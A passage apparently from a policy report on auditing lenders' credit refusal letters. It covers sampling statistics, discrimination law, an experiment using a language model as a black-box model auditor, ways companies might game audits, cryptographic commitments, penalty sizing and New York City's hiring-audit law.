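Suppose an auditor draws 300 refusal letters at random from the 4,690 that the first invented lender sent, and 12 of them give a faulty main reason. That is 4.0% of the sample, which suggests about 190 faulty letters in the quarter. A different 300 letters would give a slightly different figure, so she should report a range. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, puts the 95% range at about 2.3% to 6.9%, or roughly 110 to 320 letters. If she drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would include the true rate.

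The lower end of the range is often the most useful figure for a regulator. The lender may argue that the auditor drew an unlucky sample, but she would be unlikely to get this result if far fewer than 110 letters were faulty. If the regulator had decided beforehand to tolerate a fault rate of 1%, the lender has failed at either end.

Changes between audits are harder to interpret. Suppose the lender promises to improve, and the number of faulty letters in a sample of 300 falls from 12 to 6 the next quarter. Two samples of that size would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time even if the underlying error rate had not changed.

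The range is also valid only if the auditor picked each letter separately. If she took 30 batches of 10, each written by one employee, the letters in a batch would tend to share the same faults, and she would learn less from them. The effective sample size is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of letters, *m* is the number in each batch and ρ measures how alike the letters in a batch are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, her 300 letters give as much information as about 81 picked separately, and the range widens to 1.4% to 10.7%.

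### Finding out why letters are wrong

The 12 letters could have been flagged because of scattered mistakes, a defect that produces the same error every time, or a test that flags sound letters. The auditor should check the test first, or she may spend weeks looking for a fault that the lender's system doesn't have.

Suppose her test wrongly flags 2% of sound letters and misses 10% of faulty ones. If *t* is the true share of faulty letters, she should expect to flag 0.9*t* + 0.02(1 − *t*) of all letters. Setting this equal to the observed share of 0.04 gives a true rate of 2.3%, or about 110 faulty letters instead of 190. About half of the 12 flagged letters would then be sound. If the test wrongly flagged 4% of sound letters, the lender might not have sent any faulty ones.

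She can measure these error rates by running the test on a mix of letters she knows to be sound and letters in which she has planted faults. She should also use another method to recheck the 12 flagged letters and some of the 288 that passed. If she rechecks 50 of the letters that passed and finds one faulty, the 288 probably contain about six faulty letters, although an estimate based on one letter is very rough.

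Next, she looks for a pattern in the faults. The sample should contain about 12 letters to people whom staff refused even though they scored above the cut-off. If faults were scattered at random, she would expect to find one faulty letter or none in that group. Suppose instead that all 12 of the sample's faulty letters are in that group. Then the lender's software is probably taking reasons from the model when it should take them from the employee, as it did for the man who scored 640.

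In that case the 4.0% is misleading, because the fault rate is close to 100% for the 180 people refused by staff and close to zero for the other 4,510. Finding faults in 12 out of 12 staff refusal letters gives a 95% range of about 76% to 100%, but there is little point in refining that estimate when the lender can check all 180 letters.

A flawed test can also produce a pattern in the flagged cases. At a lender that uses a machine-learning model, all the flagged letters might cite card utilization because the auditor changed utilization without also changing the balance. If the flags disappear when she changes both, her test caused the pattern.

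Scattered mistakes are harder to trace, because an employee may pick the wrong line from a menu once and never do it again. Rerunning the letters can help trace a mistake, because ordinary software will repeat its own mistake but not the employee's. A lender can fix a software defect once and send corrected letters to everyone it affected, but to reduce scattered mistakes it has to train staff or have someone check their work.

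### What a faulty letter proves in law

Under Regulation B, giving an inaccurate reason for denying a loan can be a violation by itself. The applicant doesn't have to show that the lender meant to mislead her or that she should have got it.

The cause of the error matters mainly for the lender's defense that it had reasonable procedures to avoid clerical and electronic errors. The defense covers only unintentional errors, which the lender must correct as soon as possible after discovering them. One employee's slip could well qualify, but a fault in every letter about a staff refusal for a whole quarter probably would not, because reasonable procedures should have caught it. If the lender keeps sending such letters after the audit, it would struggle to show that the errors are unintentional.

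A mismatch between a lender's score and its decision proves less than an insurer's departure from its filed rates, because lenders may override their own cut-offs, while insurers usually must charge the rates they filed.

A false reason for a decision can also be evidence of discrimination. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000). Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, was fired after an audit of attendance records, and the company blamed his poor record-keeping. He sued for age discrimination, with evidence that his records were accurate and that a powerful manager had shown hostility to him because of his age. A jury found in his favor, but an appeals court overturned the verdict for lack of evidence that he was fired because of his age.

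The Supreme Court sided with Reeves, holding that a jury may infer discrimination if the employee makes a basic initial case and the jury has good grounds to disbelieve the employer's explanation. The employer is in the best position to know why it acted, so once its explanation fails, discrimination "may well be the most likely alternative explanation".

The jury may draw this inference but doesn't have to. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court had already held that an employee doesn't automatically win when the jury rejects the employer's reasons. *Reeves* adds that some cases are too weak to reach a jury at all, such as when the record conclusively reveals another, nondiscriminatory reason. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since quoted this limit. In *Owens v. Circassia Pharmaceuticals* (2022), the Fifth Circuit ruled against a former employee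 who had substantial evidence that her employer's reason was false but almost none that the real reason was discriminatory.

A consistency audit often uncovers an innocent reason of this kind. The man who scored 640 received a false explanation, but according to the same note that proves it false, nobody could confirm his income. Unless there is evidence against the note, it is a good answer to a discrimination claim. Without an override record, the lender would be in more trouble, because it would have sent a false letter and could not show why it refused him.

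The auditor could also sort the 12 faulty letters by group, but she would need to check many more letters before drawing a conclusion. If half the refused applicants were women, and 9 of the 12 faulty letters went to women, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

*Reeves* was an employment case that relies on a 1973 Supreme Court framework for weighing evidence. Courts have often used the framework in credit cases, although the Seventh Circuit objected in *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998) that loan applicants do not compete for the same vacancy. Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test* describes growing resistance to the framework. In autumn 2026 the Supreme Court declined to revisit it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

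Federal credit regulators may make little use of this kind of inference for now. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, reports that the CFPB told Congress it was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A false letter is circumstantial evidence, though private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still use it.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

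An audit result is only as good as the auditor's ability to find faults, which researchers can measure by planting some. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with medical models. They used data from a large stroke trial to train eight models, which predicted death, or death or dependency, from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 flawed copies, each with one planted flaw:

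- The model predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular type of stroke.
- It reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that something harmful appeared protective.
- The risk jumped or dropped at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could send invented patients to each model under audit and see the predictions, but not how the model produced them. Its instructions described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted flaws. The auditor examined every model three times, and a program judged its reports under rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

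| Type of problem | Runs that found the planted flaw | Checkable reports, all models | Failed the check | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low or high for a subgroup | 24 of 24 | 55 | 21 (38%) | 18 (33%) |
| Effect in the wrong direction | 21 of 24 | 113 | 91 (81%) | 62 (55%) |
| Sudden step in risk | 24 of 24 | 921 | 543 (59%) | 84 (9%) |
| Total | 69 of 72 | 1,089 | 655 (60%) | 164 (15%) |

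The detection rate was 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs count as only 24 independent ones, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra missed one flaw, the smallest of the reversals, in all three attempts.

It also raised many false alarms. Most of the steps that failed the check did exist but were too small to count. Their median size was 0.15 on the log-odds scale (the natural logarithm of the odds), which changes a patient's odds by about 16%, while the planted steps changed the odds by a factor of 2.7. Reports of effects in the wrong direction were much less reliable, and more than half described something that the program couldn't find in the model.

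A reported problem was also weak evidence that a model was flawed. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. When it found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first, but on a clean model the first item was often wrong. Liu and Yang therefore suggest having such an auditor propose problems and a program check each one before a person reads it.

Similar methods will probably work on credit models, because loan applications resemble these patient records and lenders use some of the same types of model, such as logistic regression and boosted trees. The median audit took only 16 minutes. Access to the internal parameters of two clean neural networks barely improved the auditor's description of them, which supports the case for black-box audits.

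The planted flaws were large for a lending decision. On the FDIC's example scale, where the odds of default double with every 31-point drop, one unit of log-odds is about 45 points. The woman who scored 571 missed the cut-off by 29 points. The flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed shifted the affected predictions by an average of 0.58 units, or about 26 points. An error of that size could easily decide whether a borderline applicant gets a loan.

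Some lenders' models have more than a thousand inputs, compared with the 25 in the test, so a flaw could go unnoticed in many more places. The test also covered only predictions, not refusal letters, knockout rules or staff.

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the three kinds of flaw. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check, although its design made false alarms very unlikely. A regulator checking refusal letters already knows many of the faults to look for, such as a reason that isn't an input to the model. An ordinary program is probably the better tool for those. A language model may be more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to list, but the experiment doesn't show how well a language model would do that, because the instructions named the kinds of problem.

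### Choosing what an explanation should reveal

An accurate explanation can still leave out what a regulator most wants to know. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, studied this with about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They simulated a lender that predicted repayment from 518 variables and a regulator that wanted similar scores for minority and other applicants.

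The regulator couldn't take in the whole model, so it looked at a summary that described the scores using only five variables. It set the weight each variable had to have in the summary and otherwise let the lender build the model that predicted best. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the variables. A general summary used those that best predicted repayment, mostly records of past payment trouble. A targeted summary used those most closely related to minority status, including a person's average credit card limit.

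In each case the lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%:

| Lender's model | Approval gap between other and minority applicants | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no constraint | 4.5 percentage points | 0.0934 |
| Simple model with five variables | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | Almost zero | 0.1031 |

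The targeted summary nearly eliminated the gap but reduced accuracy slightly more than the general one did. Both did better than forcing the lender to use a simple model. In a second experiment, where the regulator worried about losses in a recession, the choice of summary made little difference because both summaries relied on variables that reflected past credit trouble.

A real regulator would find this harder, because the simulated one could work out its own ideal model and calculate the required weights from it. The researchers also had to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and everyone in the main sample had obtained a card.

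The result still matters for consistency audits because refusal letters, which list the factors that lowered each applicant's score most, resemble the general summary more than the targeted one. A factor closely related to race may rarely rank high enough to appear in a letter. Checking the stated reasons is the right way to find out whether letters are true, but a regulator concerned about a gap between groups should also test the factors most closely related to group membership.

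### When an explanation is too narrow to fail

Passing a test can also mean very little if the explanation covers only a few people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure an explanation's error as the share of the people it covers for whom its answer differs from the system's.

Suppose a lender writes to tell a rejected applicant that it refuses people with less than a year in their job and more than $10,000 of debt. If 200 applicants fit that description and the lender refused 190 of them, the explanation's error rate is 5%. If the letter said instead that the lender refuses anyone whose file is identical to hers, the error rate would be zero, but she would learn nothing from it. An auditor who reports a low error rate for such explanations should therefore also report how many people each one covers.

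The paper measures the share of people whose explanations have errors above a chosen limit, because an average error can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that when the auditor has too few cases, whatever method she uses, her estimate of that share will be wrong at least a third of the time for some system and set of explanations.

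It may still be possible to audit refusal letters, because the proof doesn't apply to an auditor who can choose her own queries. The framework leaves out Shapley values, which don't state a rule for similar applicants. But the researchers' warning that passing is "necessary but not sufficient" applies beyond the framework, since an explanation can agree with the system's decisions and still mislead its reader.

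### A lender that passes every comparison

Suppose the first invented lender adds the loan default rate at the applicant's college to its scorecard, a factor Earnest's models allegedly used. Anyone from a college with a high rate loses 40 points. An applicant who would have scored 625 now scores 585, so the lender rejects her and cites her college's default rate as the main reason in its letter.

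The decision follows from the score. Removing the penalty would raise her score to 625, so the stated reason is faithful, and removing it would also have changed the outcome. The auditor finds no mismatch in her case, and if the lender treats everyone this way, the mismatch rate for the quarter is zero.

Suppose that 1,000 Black applicants and 1,000 white applicants would have scored between 600 and 639 without the new factor. If 30% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white applicants went to colleges with high default rates, 300 Black applicants and 100 white applicants are denied loans because of the factor. All 400 letters are true, but to judge whether the factor is justified, someone would have to find out how much it improves predictions and whether another factor would do as well with less harm.

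The lender's honesty also makes discrimination harder to prove, because a plaintiff can't point to a false explanation as a sign of a hidden motive. The Fifth Circuit's *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation* (2026) is a partial parallel. The company openly granted franchises only to Christians and turned down a Jewish applicant, who sued under a statute that covers racial but not religious discrimination. He lost because there was no evidence that the policy was a cover for ethnic discrimination. The company's franchisees included at least two ethnic Jews. A lender couldn't copy this policy, since ECOA prohibits religious discrimination, but it could defend a college factor in much the same way.

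Regulation B no longer recognizes disparate impact, but some legal options remain. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep checking for intentional discrimination, including discrimination through proxies, and notes that the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still recognize disparate impact. An applicant harmed by the college factor when seeking a personal loan unrelated to housing would probably have to rely on state law unless she could prove intent.

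A lender can also pass an audit with scores that misstate risk. Repayment records will eventually reveal some of these errors, but Blattner and colleagues point out that bad results can come from bad luck as well as bad choices. If many borrowers default during a recession, the regulator can't tell from the defaults alone whether the lender's model was poor.

Errors in an applicant's data are even harder to catch. If a credit bureau wrongly records three late payments, the lender's model will lower her score, the lender will refuse her, and the refusal letter will correctly give late payments as the reason. A replay will use the same false record and return the same score. The auditor has no reason to suspect the record, but the applicant knows she paid on time and can see from the letter which entry to dispute.

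## How companies could game the audit, and the safeguards

The checks described so far will catch many of a lender's honest mistakes. A lender that wants to pass without sending truthful letters is harder to catch, because it can adapt to what it expects the auditor to do. The auditor can look for signs of this in the data, and she can make the lender commit to its methods, model and records before it knows which cases she will check.

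### Reasons too vague to test

A lender can give reasons so broad that the audit can rarely disprove them. Suppose its table of phrases lets "credit history" stand for 40 different inputs, and each input has a 10% chance of having noticeably lowered a given applicant's score. If the inputs are independent, at least one will have noticeably lowered the score for 98.5% of applicants, so the phrase would pass the counterfactual test for almost anyone. A phrase covering three inputs would pass by luck for only 27% of applicants.

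The auditor can measure this directly by attaching each phrase to randomly chosen refused applicants and running the usual test. If "credit history" passes for 98% of them, then passing for the people whose letters contained it means little. The count that reveals omitted factors also helps. If most of the 3,510 people refused for low scores received the same two-word phrase, although their largest shortfalls were on different factors, the phrase is hiding those differences.

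The remedy is a rule that each phrase used to state a reason may cover only a few closely related inputs. Regulation B already requires specific reasons, but its wording is general enough that companies could dispute what counts as specific.

### Choosing the most presentable explanation

A lender that gives precise reasons can still choose among several defensible ones. In their January 2026 paper on cherry-picking, Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender, Bob, who turns down Alice for a loan. Bob finds that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, or if her file had said she was a man. He has said he prefers explanations with fewer changes, which favors the second explanation, but he sends her the first.

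The paper counts an explanation as cherry-picked if the company's models and methods could have produced another one for the same applicant that ranks higher under the company's own rule. That rule might, for example, favor explanations that change fewer factors. Outsiders can't fully apply this definition, because they see only the models, methods and ranking rule that the company says it used.

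The researchers tested detection on a public income dataset. They simulated a company that avoided explanations involving sex, marital status or family relationship, and gave the auditor the code and ten possible explanations for each person. When the company claimed to prefer the smallest overall change, the auditor could see that some of its explanations weren't the best available. When it claimed to prefer the fewest changed factors, many explanations tied, and she found nothing wrong among the first ten people. Among the first 100, she found eight explanations that were worse than the best alternative. If 8% of explanations are faulty, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 43% of the time, so checking more cases is one safeguard.

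An audit helps less if the auditor doesn't know the seeds, the starting numbers for the software's random steps. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering the same 500 people. One run in each pair could change any factor, while the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer factors on average, so its explanations looked better by that measure. An auditor therefore can't find cherry-picking just by looking for poor explanations.

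An auditor who has only the explanations is in the worst position. The paper proves that she can't detect cherry-picking unless something limits the models and methods the company could have used. If she knows of such a limit, she can sometimes detect a false account. For example, a scorecard that only adds up points can't make higher income help men and hurt women, so explanations that imply this pattern didn't come from that scorecard.

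These experiments used counterfactual explanations generated by a partly random search. A lender listing the principal reasons from a scorecard has far fewer options, but it still chooses a baseline, a comparison group and a way of grouping related inputs. It can also try several procedures and disclose only one, and an auditor can't rule this out even with all the disclosed code.

The best safeguard is to fix the method in advance:

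1. Before the quarter begins, the lender files its explanation method, baseline, grouping of inputs, table of phrases and rule for breaking ties. If the method involves chance or a search, it also files the seeds and the number of model queries allowed.
2. The auditor recalculates the reasons in a sample of letters using the filed method, and treats any difference as a fault.
3. If the lender wants to change the method, the change applies only to later letters.

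A lender could still try several methods on last year's applicants and file the one whose reasons it likes best. The auditor can look for this by recalculating the sample under the other lawful baseline and reporting which factors become more common. A regulator could remove the choice by prescribing one method for all lenders. Hinns and colleagues recommend common standards of this kind in fields such as banking.

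### Showing the auditor a different system

Companies sometimes clean up exactly what a regulator looks at. Meta learned that Japanese regulators were judging its efforts against scam advertisements by searching its public Ad Library. According to a Reuters report on internal documents (republished in Carrier Management, 2025), Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They found fewer than 100 in the last week of the effort and none in the final four days.

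Meta replied that this was not misleading, because the deleted advertisements disappeared from its platforms too. That is a fair point about those advertisements, but the regulators' searches no longer gave a good estimate of how many scams remained under other search terms.

A lender could also handle applications more carefully when it knows the auditor will rerun them, or use a different version of its model to answer the auditor. Altering a few answers may be enough to hide unequal treatment. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups. Two altered answers would hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups' approval rates.

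**Matching the replay to people's letters.** The auditor can ask the applicants in her sample for copies of the letters they received, which the lender can no longer change. She then checks whether the replay returns the same decisions and reasons as the letters.

Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the chance of catching altered answers with cases whose true answers the auditor already knows:

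chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m* / *n*)^*k*

Here *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number the lender has altered, *k* is the number of known cases, and *q* is the chance that the lender can't recognize a known case. Suppose the lender alters 12 of 300 answers and *q* is 0.8. The auditor has a 28% chance of catching at least one alteration with letters from 10 applicants, and an 80% chance with letters from 50. The applicants who reply don't have to be typical, as long as the lender can't predict who they will be.

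To check whether a lender treats test cases differently from real applications, an auditor can ask volunteers to apply as ordinary customers. The auditor later submits the same details through the official test channel. If the lender treats 10% of such cases differently in the two channels, 30 volunteers give the auditor a 96% chance of seeing at least one difference. Both submissions must use the same credit report and model version, or the auditor could mistake the effect of a new debt or a model update for deception.

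**Hiding the sample.** The lender can't tailor its answers to 300 cases if it doesn't know which 300 the auditor will read. Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer a much larger set of cases, from which the auditor retrieves a sample using a cryptographic method that hides which cases she chose. Each retrieval took under four seconds, even from an eight-gigabyte database. In their calculations, using datasets that included credit card defaults, the chance of detecting manipulation often roughly doubled. It stayed very low for a dataset in which the gap between groups was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of cases.

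The doubling may be too optimistic, because the paper's theorem gives a number of altered answers that is enough to pass, and a company might manage with fewer. A regulator with examination powers could more simply demand the answers for all 10,000 applications, so the cryptographic version is more useful for an auditor entitled to see only a sample.

Auditors should keep their test data private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that a company that knows the auditor's reference data can always pass if at least one model both suits the company and fits the data. If a regulator used the same published test cases every year, its audits would soon measure how well lenders had prepared for those cases.

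When a language model makes the decisions, outsiders can test whether the company has swapped it for another. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a vendor's answers with those from a genuine copy of the model, using queries that don't look like a test. With a few hundred queries costing cents, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, could detect a substitute that handled 10% of requests. Their test also met its target for false alarms on all 26 honest services they tried. Comparisons with a genuine copy work well for published models, but if a lender has adapted a model privately, the regulator would need a copy of that version.

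### Refusals that never reach the audit

A lender can lower its mismatch rate by refusing people at a stage the audit doesn't cover. Suppose a regulator checks only refusals based on the score. In the next quarter, the first invented lender adds knockout rules. Knockout refusals rise from 1,000 to 2,600, and score refusals fall from 3,510 to 1,910. The lender still refuses 4,690 people, but the audit now covers 41% of them instead of 75%.

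A quarterly table of outcomes by stage would reveal this. The change may have a good business reason, so the auditor should ask for one and check the new rules and their letters too.

A lender can also turn people away before they officially apply. Its website might advise them not to continue, or its staff might class their files as withdrawn or incomplete, so they never get a letter with reasons. The auditor should count everyone who submitted any information. If 12,000 people started the form and the lender recorded 10,000 applications, the auditor needs to know what happened to the other 2,000. Many people abandon forms for their own reasons, so a sudden rise in that number after the audit rule takes effect is better evidence of gaming than the number itself. Covert testers can also report where the lender turned them away.

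Regulators should also watch related products that the audit doesn't cover. When Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers, scam ads fell there, but Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. A lender whose personal loans are audited might similarly steer weak applicants towards an unaudited product.

### Human review in name only

Some legal duties depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. A lender may therefore say that an employee made the decision when she only approved the software's recommendation. Always agreeing with the software doesn't alone prove that an employee's review was superficial, as Crenshaw's objection to Colorado's draft rules implies.

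Timing is better evidence of whether an employee reviewed the files. An employee who signs off 240 files in an hour spends an average of 15 seconds on each. Logs can also show whether she opened the payslips and had the authority to depart from the recommendation.

The auditor can also plant test files in the employee's queue, with the managers' agreement but without the employee's knowledge. In each file, the payslip contradicts the income on the form and the software recommends approval. A reviewer who notices half of such contradictions would miss ten in a row less than once in a thousand times. If the employee approves all ten, the lender can hardly call her work a real review. The test depends on the managers keeping the secret, so the auditor should also check the timing on ordinary files.

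### Altered records and cryptographic commitments

If a lender changes its records after a decision, the auditor may find a replay that doesn't match the log, a letter that differs from the lender's copy, or an override note written weeks after the decision. A lender that changed all its records consistently might leave none of these signs.

A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor detect later changes to a lender's records. At the end of each day, the lender's software combines the day's records with a random number, calculates a short string from them, and sends the string to the regulator. The regulator can't learn anything about the records from the string, and in practice the lender can't find different records that would produce the same one. When the audit begins, the auditor recalculates the string from the records the lender hands over, and the two strings won't match if anyone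 has changed even one cut-off.

The same method can hold the lender to one version of its model. The lender commits to the model before using it, and the auditor later checks that she is testing the same one. This guards against unannounced changes as well as deliberate swaps. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

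*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking commitments to a bank's model, data and test results for each supervisory period. This part is only a design so far, but calculating the commitments takes very little computing.

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed since the lender committed to it, but not that the record was true to begin with, so evidence from the applicant is valuable here too. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a system in which the applicant's side gives the auditor a commitment to her application when she applies. If the lender later claims that she reported a lower income, the auditor can tell that the lender altered her application.

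### Zero-knowledge proofs

Checking a commitment to a model ordinarily requires someone to see the model file. A zero-knowledge proof lets a lender prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through an example in which a financial institution must prove that its credit risk scores came from the approved model.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanations. The company first commits to its model and to the settings of its explanation method, a version of LIME. When a customer applies, she and the company each contribute a random number. The two numbers together determine the method's random steps, so the company can't keep rerunning the method until it gets an explanation it likes. The company then sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that the committed model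 and method produced them, and her software checks the proof.

Franzese and colleagues' system can prove that a lender's approval rates for two groups stayed within a set limit and that its answers came from the committed model. Uddin and colleagues tested a similar fairness measure on 32,768 real mortgage applications, split into 32 batches. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) lets a company prove that it trained its model by the declared method on the data it committed to. It works for XGBoost, a popular way of building models from many small decision trees.

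| System | What the company proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | The committed model and method produced this explanation | Up to 1.5 minutes to make a proof and 0.12 seconds to check it |
| Franzese and colleagues | Group approval rates are within a limit, using the committed model | 0.23 seconds while the customer waits, then from 0.005 to 9.7 seconds per application, depending on the model |
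| Uddin and colleagues | The gap between groups' approval rates in a batch of 1,024 applications | Under 4 seconds per batch |
| Melissaris and colleagues | The declared training produced the model | 22 to 38 minutes and 61 gigabytes of data traffic, for a credit default dataset |

At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for all 3,510 score refusals at the first invented lender would take about 88 hours on a server like the one Yadav and colleagues used, which is manageable for a quarter's letters. Proving times have also been falling. *FairZK* (2025) reports proving fairness 3.1 to 1,789 times faster, depending on the model and dataset.

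The bigger problem is how little these proofs cover. Yadav and colleagues tested small neural networks and forests of five or six trees, with at most 23 inputs, but some lenders' models have more than a thousand inputs. Uddin and colleagues' tools couldn't handle gradient-boosted trees, the type of model XGBoost builds. None of the four systems covers cases where an employee overrides the model.

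A proof that a lender ran LIME correctly doesn't show that LIME gave the true reason for a decision. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a company from training a model to produce harmless-looking explanations. A proof of training would help only if someone has also checked the training data and method.

Even a valid proof may apply only to the cases in the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could be over 99% accurate on audit data that the company had seen beforehand but less than 30% accurate on fresh data. The company should therefore commit to its model before seeing the test cases, and the auditor should not reuse them.

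Secure hardware is a simpler alternative. The lender runs its model in a protected part of a computer chip, which certifies that the agreed program ran. Uddin and colleagues concede that this is faster and easier to deploy today, but the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found security flaws in such chips.

Examiners who can inspect a model confidentially have little need for either technology. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful to those who can't, such as applicants or a credit union whose vendor won't disclose its model. For most audits, daily commitments and letters collected from applicants would achieve more with much less effort.

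### How large the penalty must be

Safeguards raise the chance of detection, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter companies from breaking the rules. A company that considers only money will comply when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than what it saves by not complying.

Suppose the first invented lender would save $200,000 by leaving its letter software unfixed. If 0.1% of its letters are faulty, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one, so the fine must exceed $200,000 / 0.26, or about $770,000, to deter it. If 1% are faulty, the chance is 95% and a fine of about $210,000 is enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds other losses from getting caught to the fine in its version of this condition. If getting caught would also cost the lender $100,000 in lost business, the fine in the first case could fall to about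 $670,000.

Repeated audits also make deficiencies more likely to be caught. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and has an 80% chance of noticing a deficiency in any control she inspects. Her chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% in one year (8/20 × 0.8) and 69% over three. The book argues that regulators should improve detection or target inspections better instead of hiring more auditors. But with these figures, perfect detection would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. A program that checks every letter would achieve that coverage without many more staff.

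If the lender faced three audits, each with a 26% chance of detecting the fault, the combined chance of detection would be 59%. If the $200,000 is a one-off saving, the penalty would then need to exceed only about $340,000. This assumes that each audit's chance of detecting the fault is independent of the others. If the auditor's test can't detect a fault, all three audits will miss it.

A fine is also a stronger deterrent if the regulator bases it on the estimated total number of faulty letters rather than the number found in the sample. If 47 of 4,690 letters were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain about three. At $10,000 a letter, a fine on those three would be $30,000, far less than the lender saved, while a fine on the estimated total would be about $470,000. Taiwan's regulators told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that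 the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

Companies respond to what they think the chance of getting caught is, which may differ from the real chance. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) makes this point about hidden inspections. If the lender thinks its chance of getting caught is 10% when it is really 26%, only a penalty above $2 million will deter it. A regulator should therefore publish how many letters and covert applications it checks each year, but keep secret which ones.

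Raising fines can also deter less cheating than expected if the regulator responds by inspecting less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties". In a simple model where each side reacts to the other, a larger penalty makes cheating less attractive, so the regulator has less reason to inspect. Inspections become rarer until companies cheat as often as before. Researchers dispute how well this result holds when the two sides interact repeatedly, but a regulator can avoid the problem by committing to a fixed number of audits, however good compliance looks.

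## Writing the requirement into a rule

A rule requiring regular audits needs to specify which decisions the audits cover, who does them and how often, how many errors to tolerate, what to publish and what happens to a lender that fails. New York City made most of these choices for hiring software in 2021, and some of them left its law very hard to enforce.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different races and sexes, so it tests fairness, not consistency. According to CIO Dive, the city's Department of Consumer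 and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The investigators couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

New York City's law on AI in hiring covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that an earlier draft of the city's rules would have covered most automated hiring tools, and quotes the researcher Jacob Metcalf as saying that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law applies to them. The law firm Fisher Phillips likewise writes in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*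 that an employer can properly say the law doesn't apply if human managers play the predominant role in decisions.

Nearly all the posted audits reported that every group's selection rate was more than 80% of the highest group's, the threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have selected groups at such similar rates, or employers with worse results may have posted nothing. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly, but a bad result could help someone sue, so it was often safer not to post.

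In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). An agency can't find these employers by checking only what employers post.

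The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, but the study won't close the gap in scope. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would close that gap and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

### Which decisions to cover

A credit rule could cover only decisions made with AI, only those in which software played a large part, or every refusal for which the law requires reasons.

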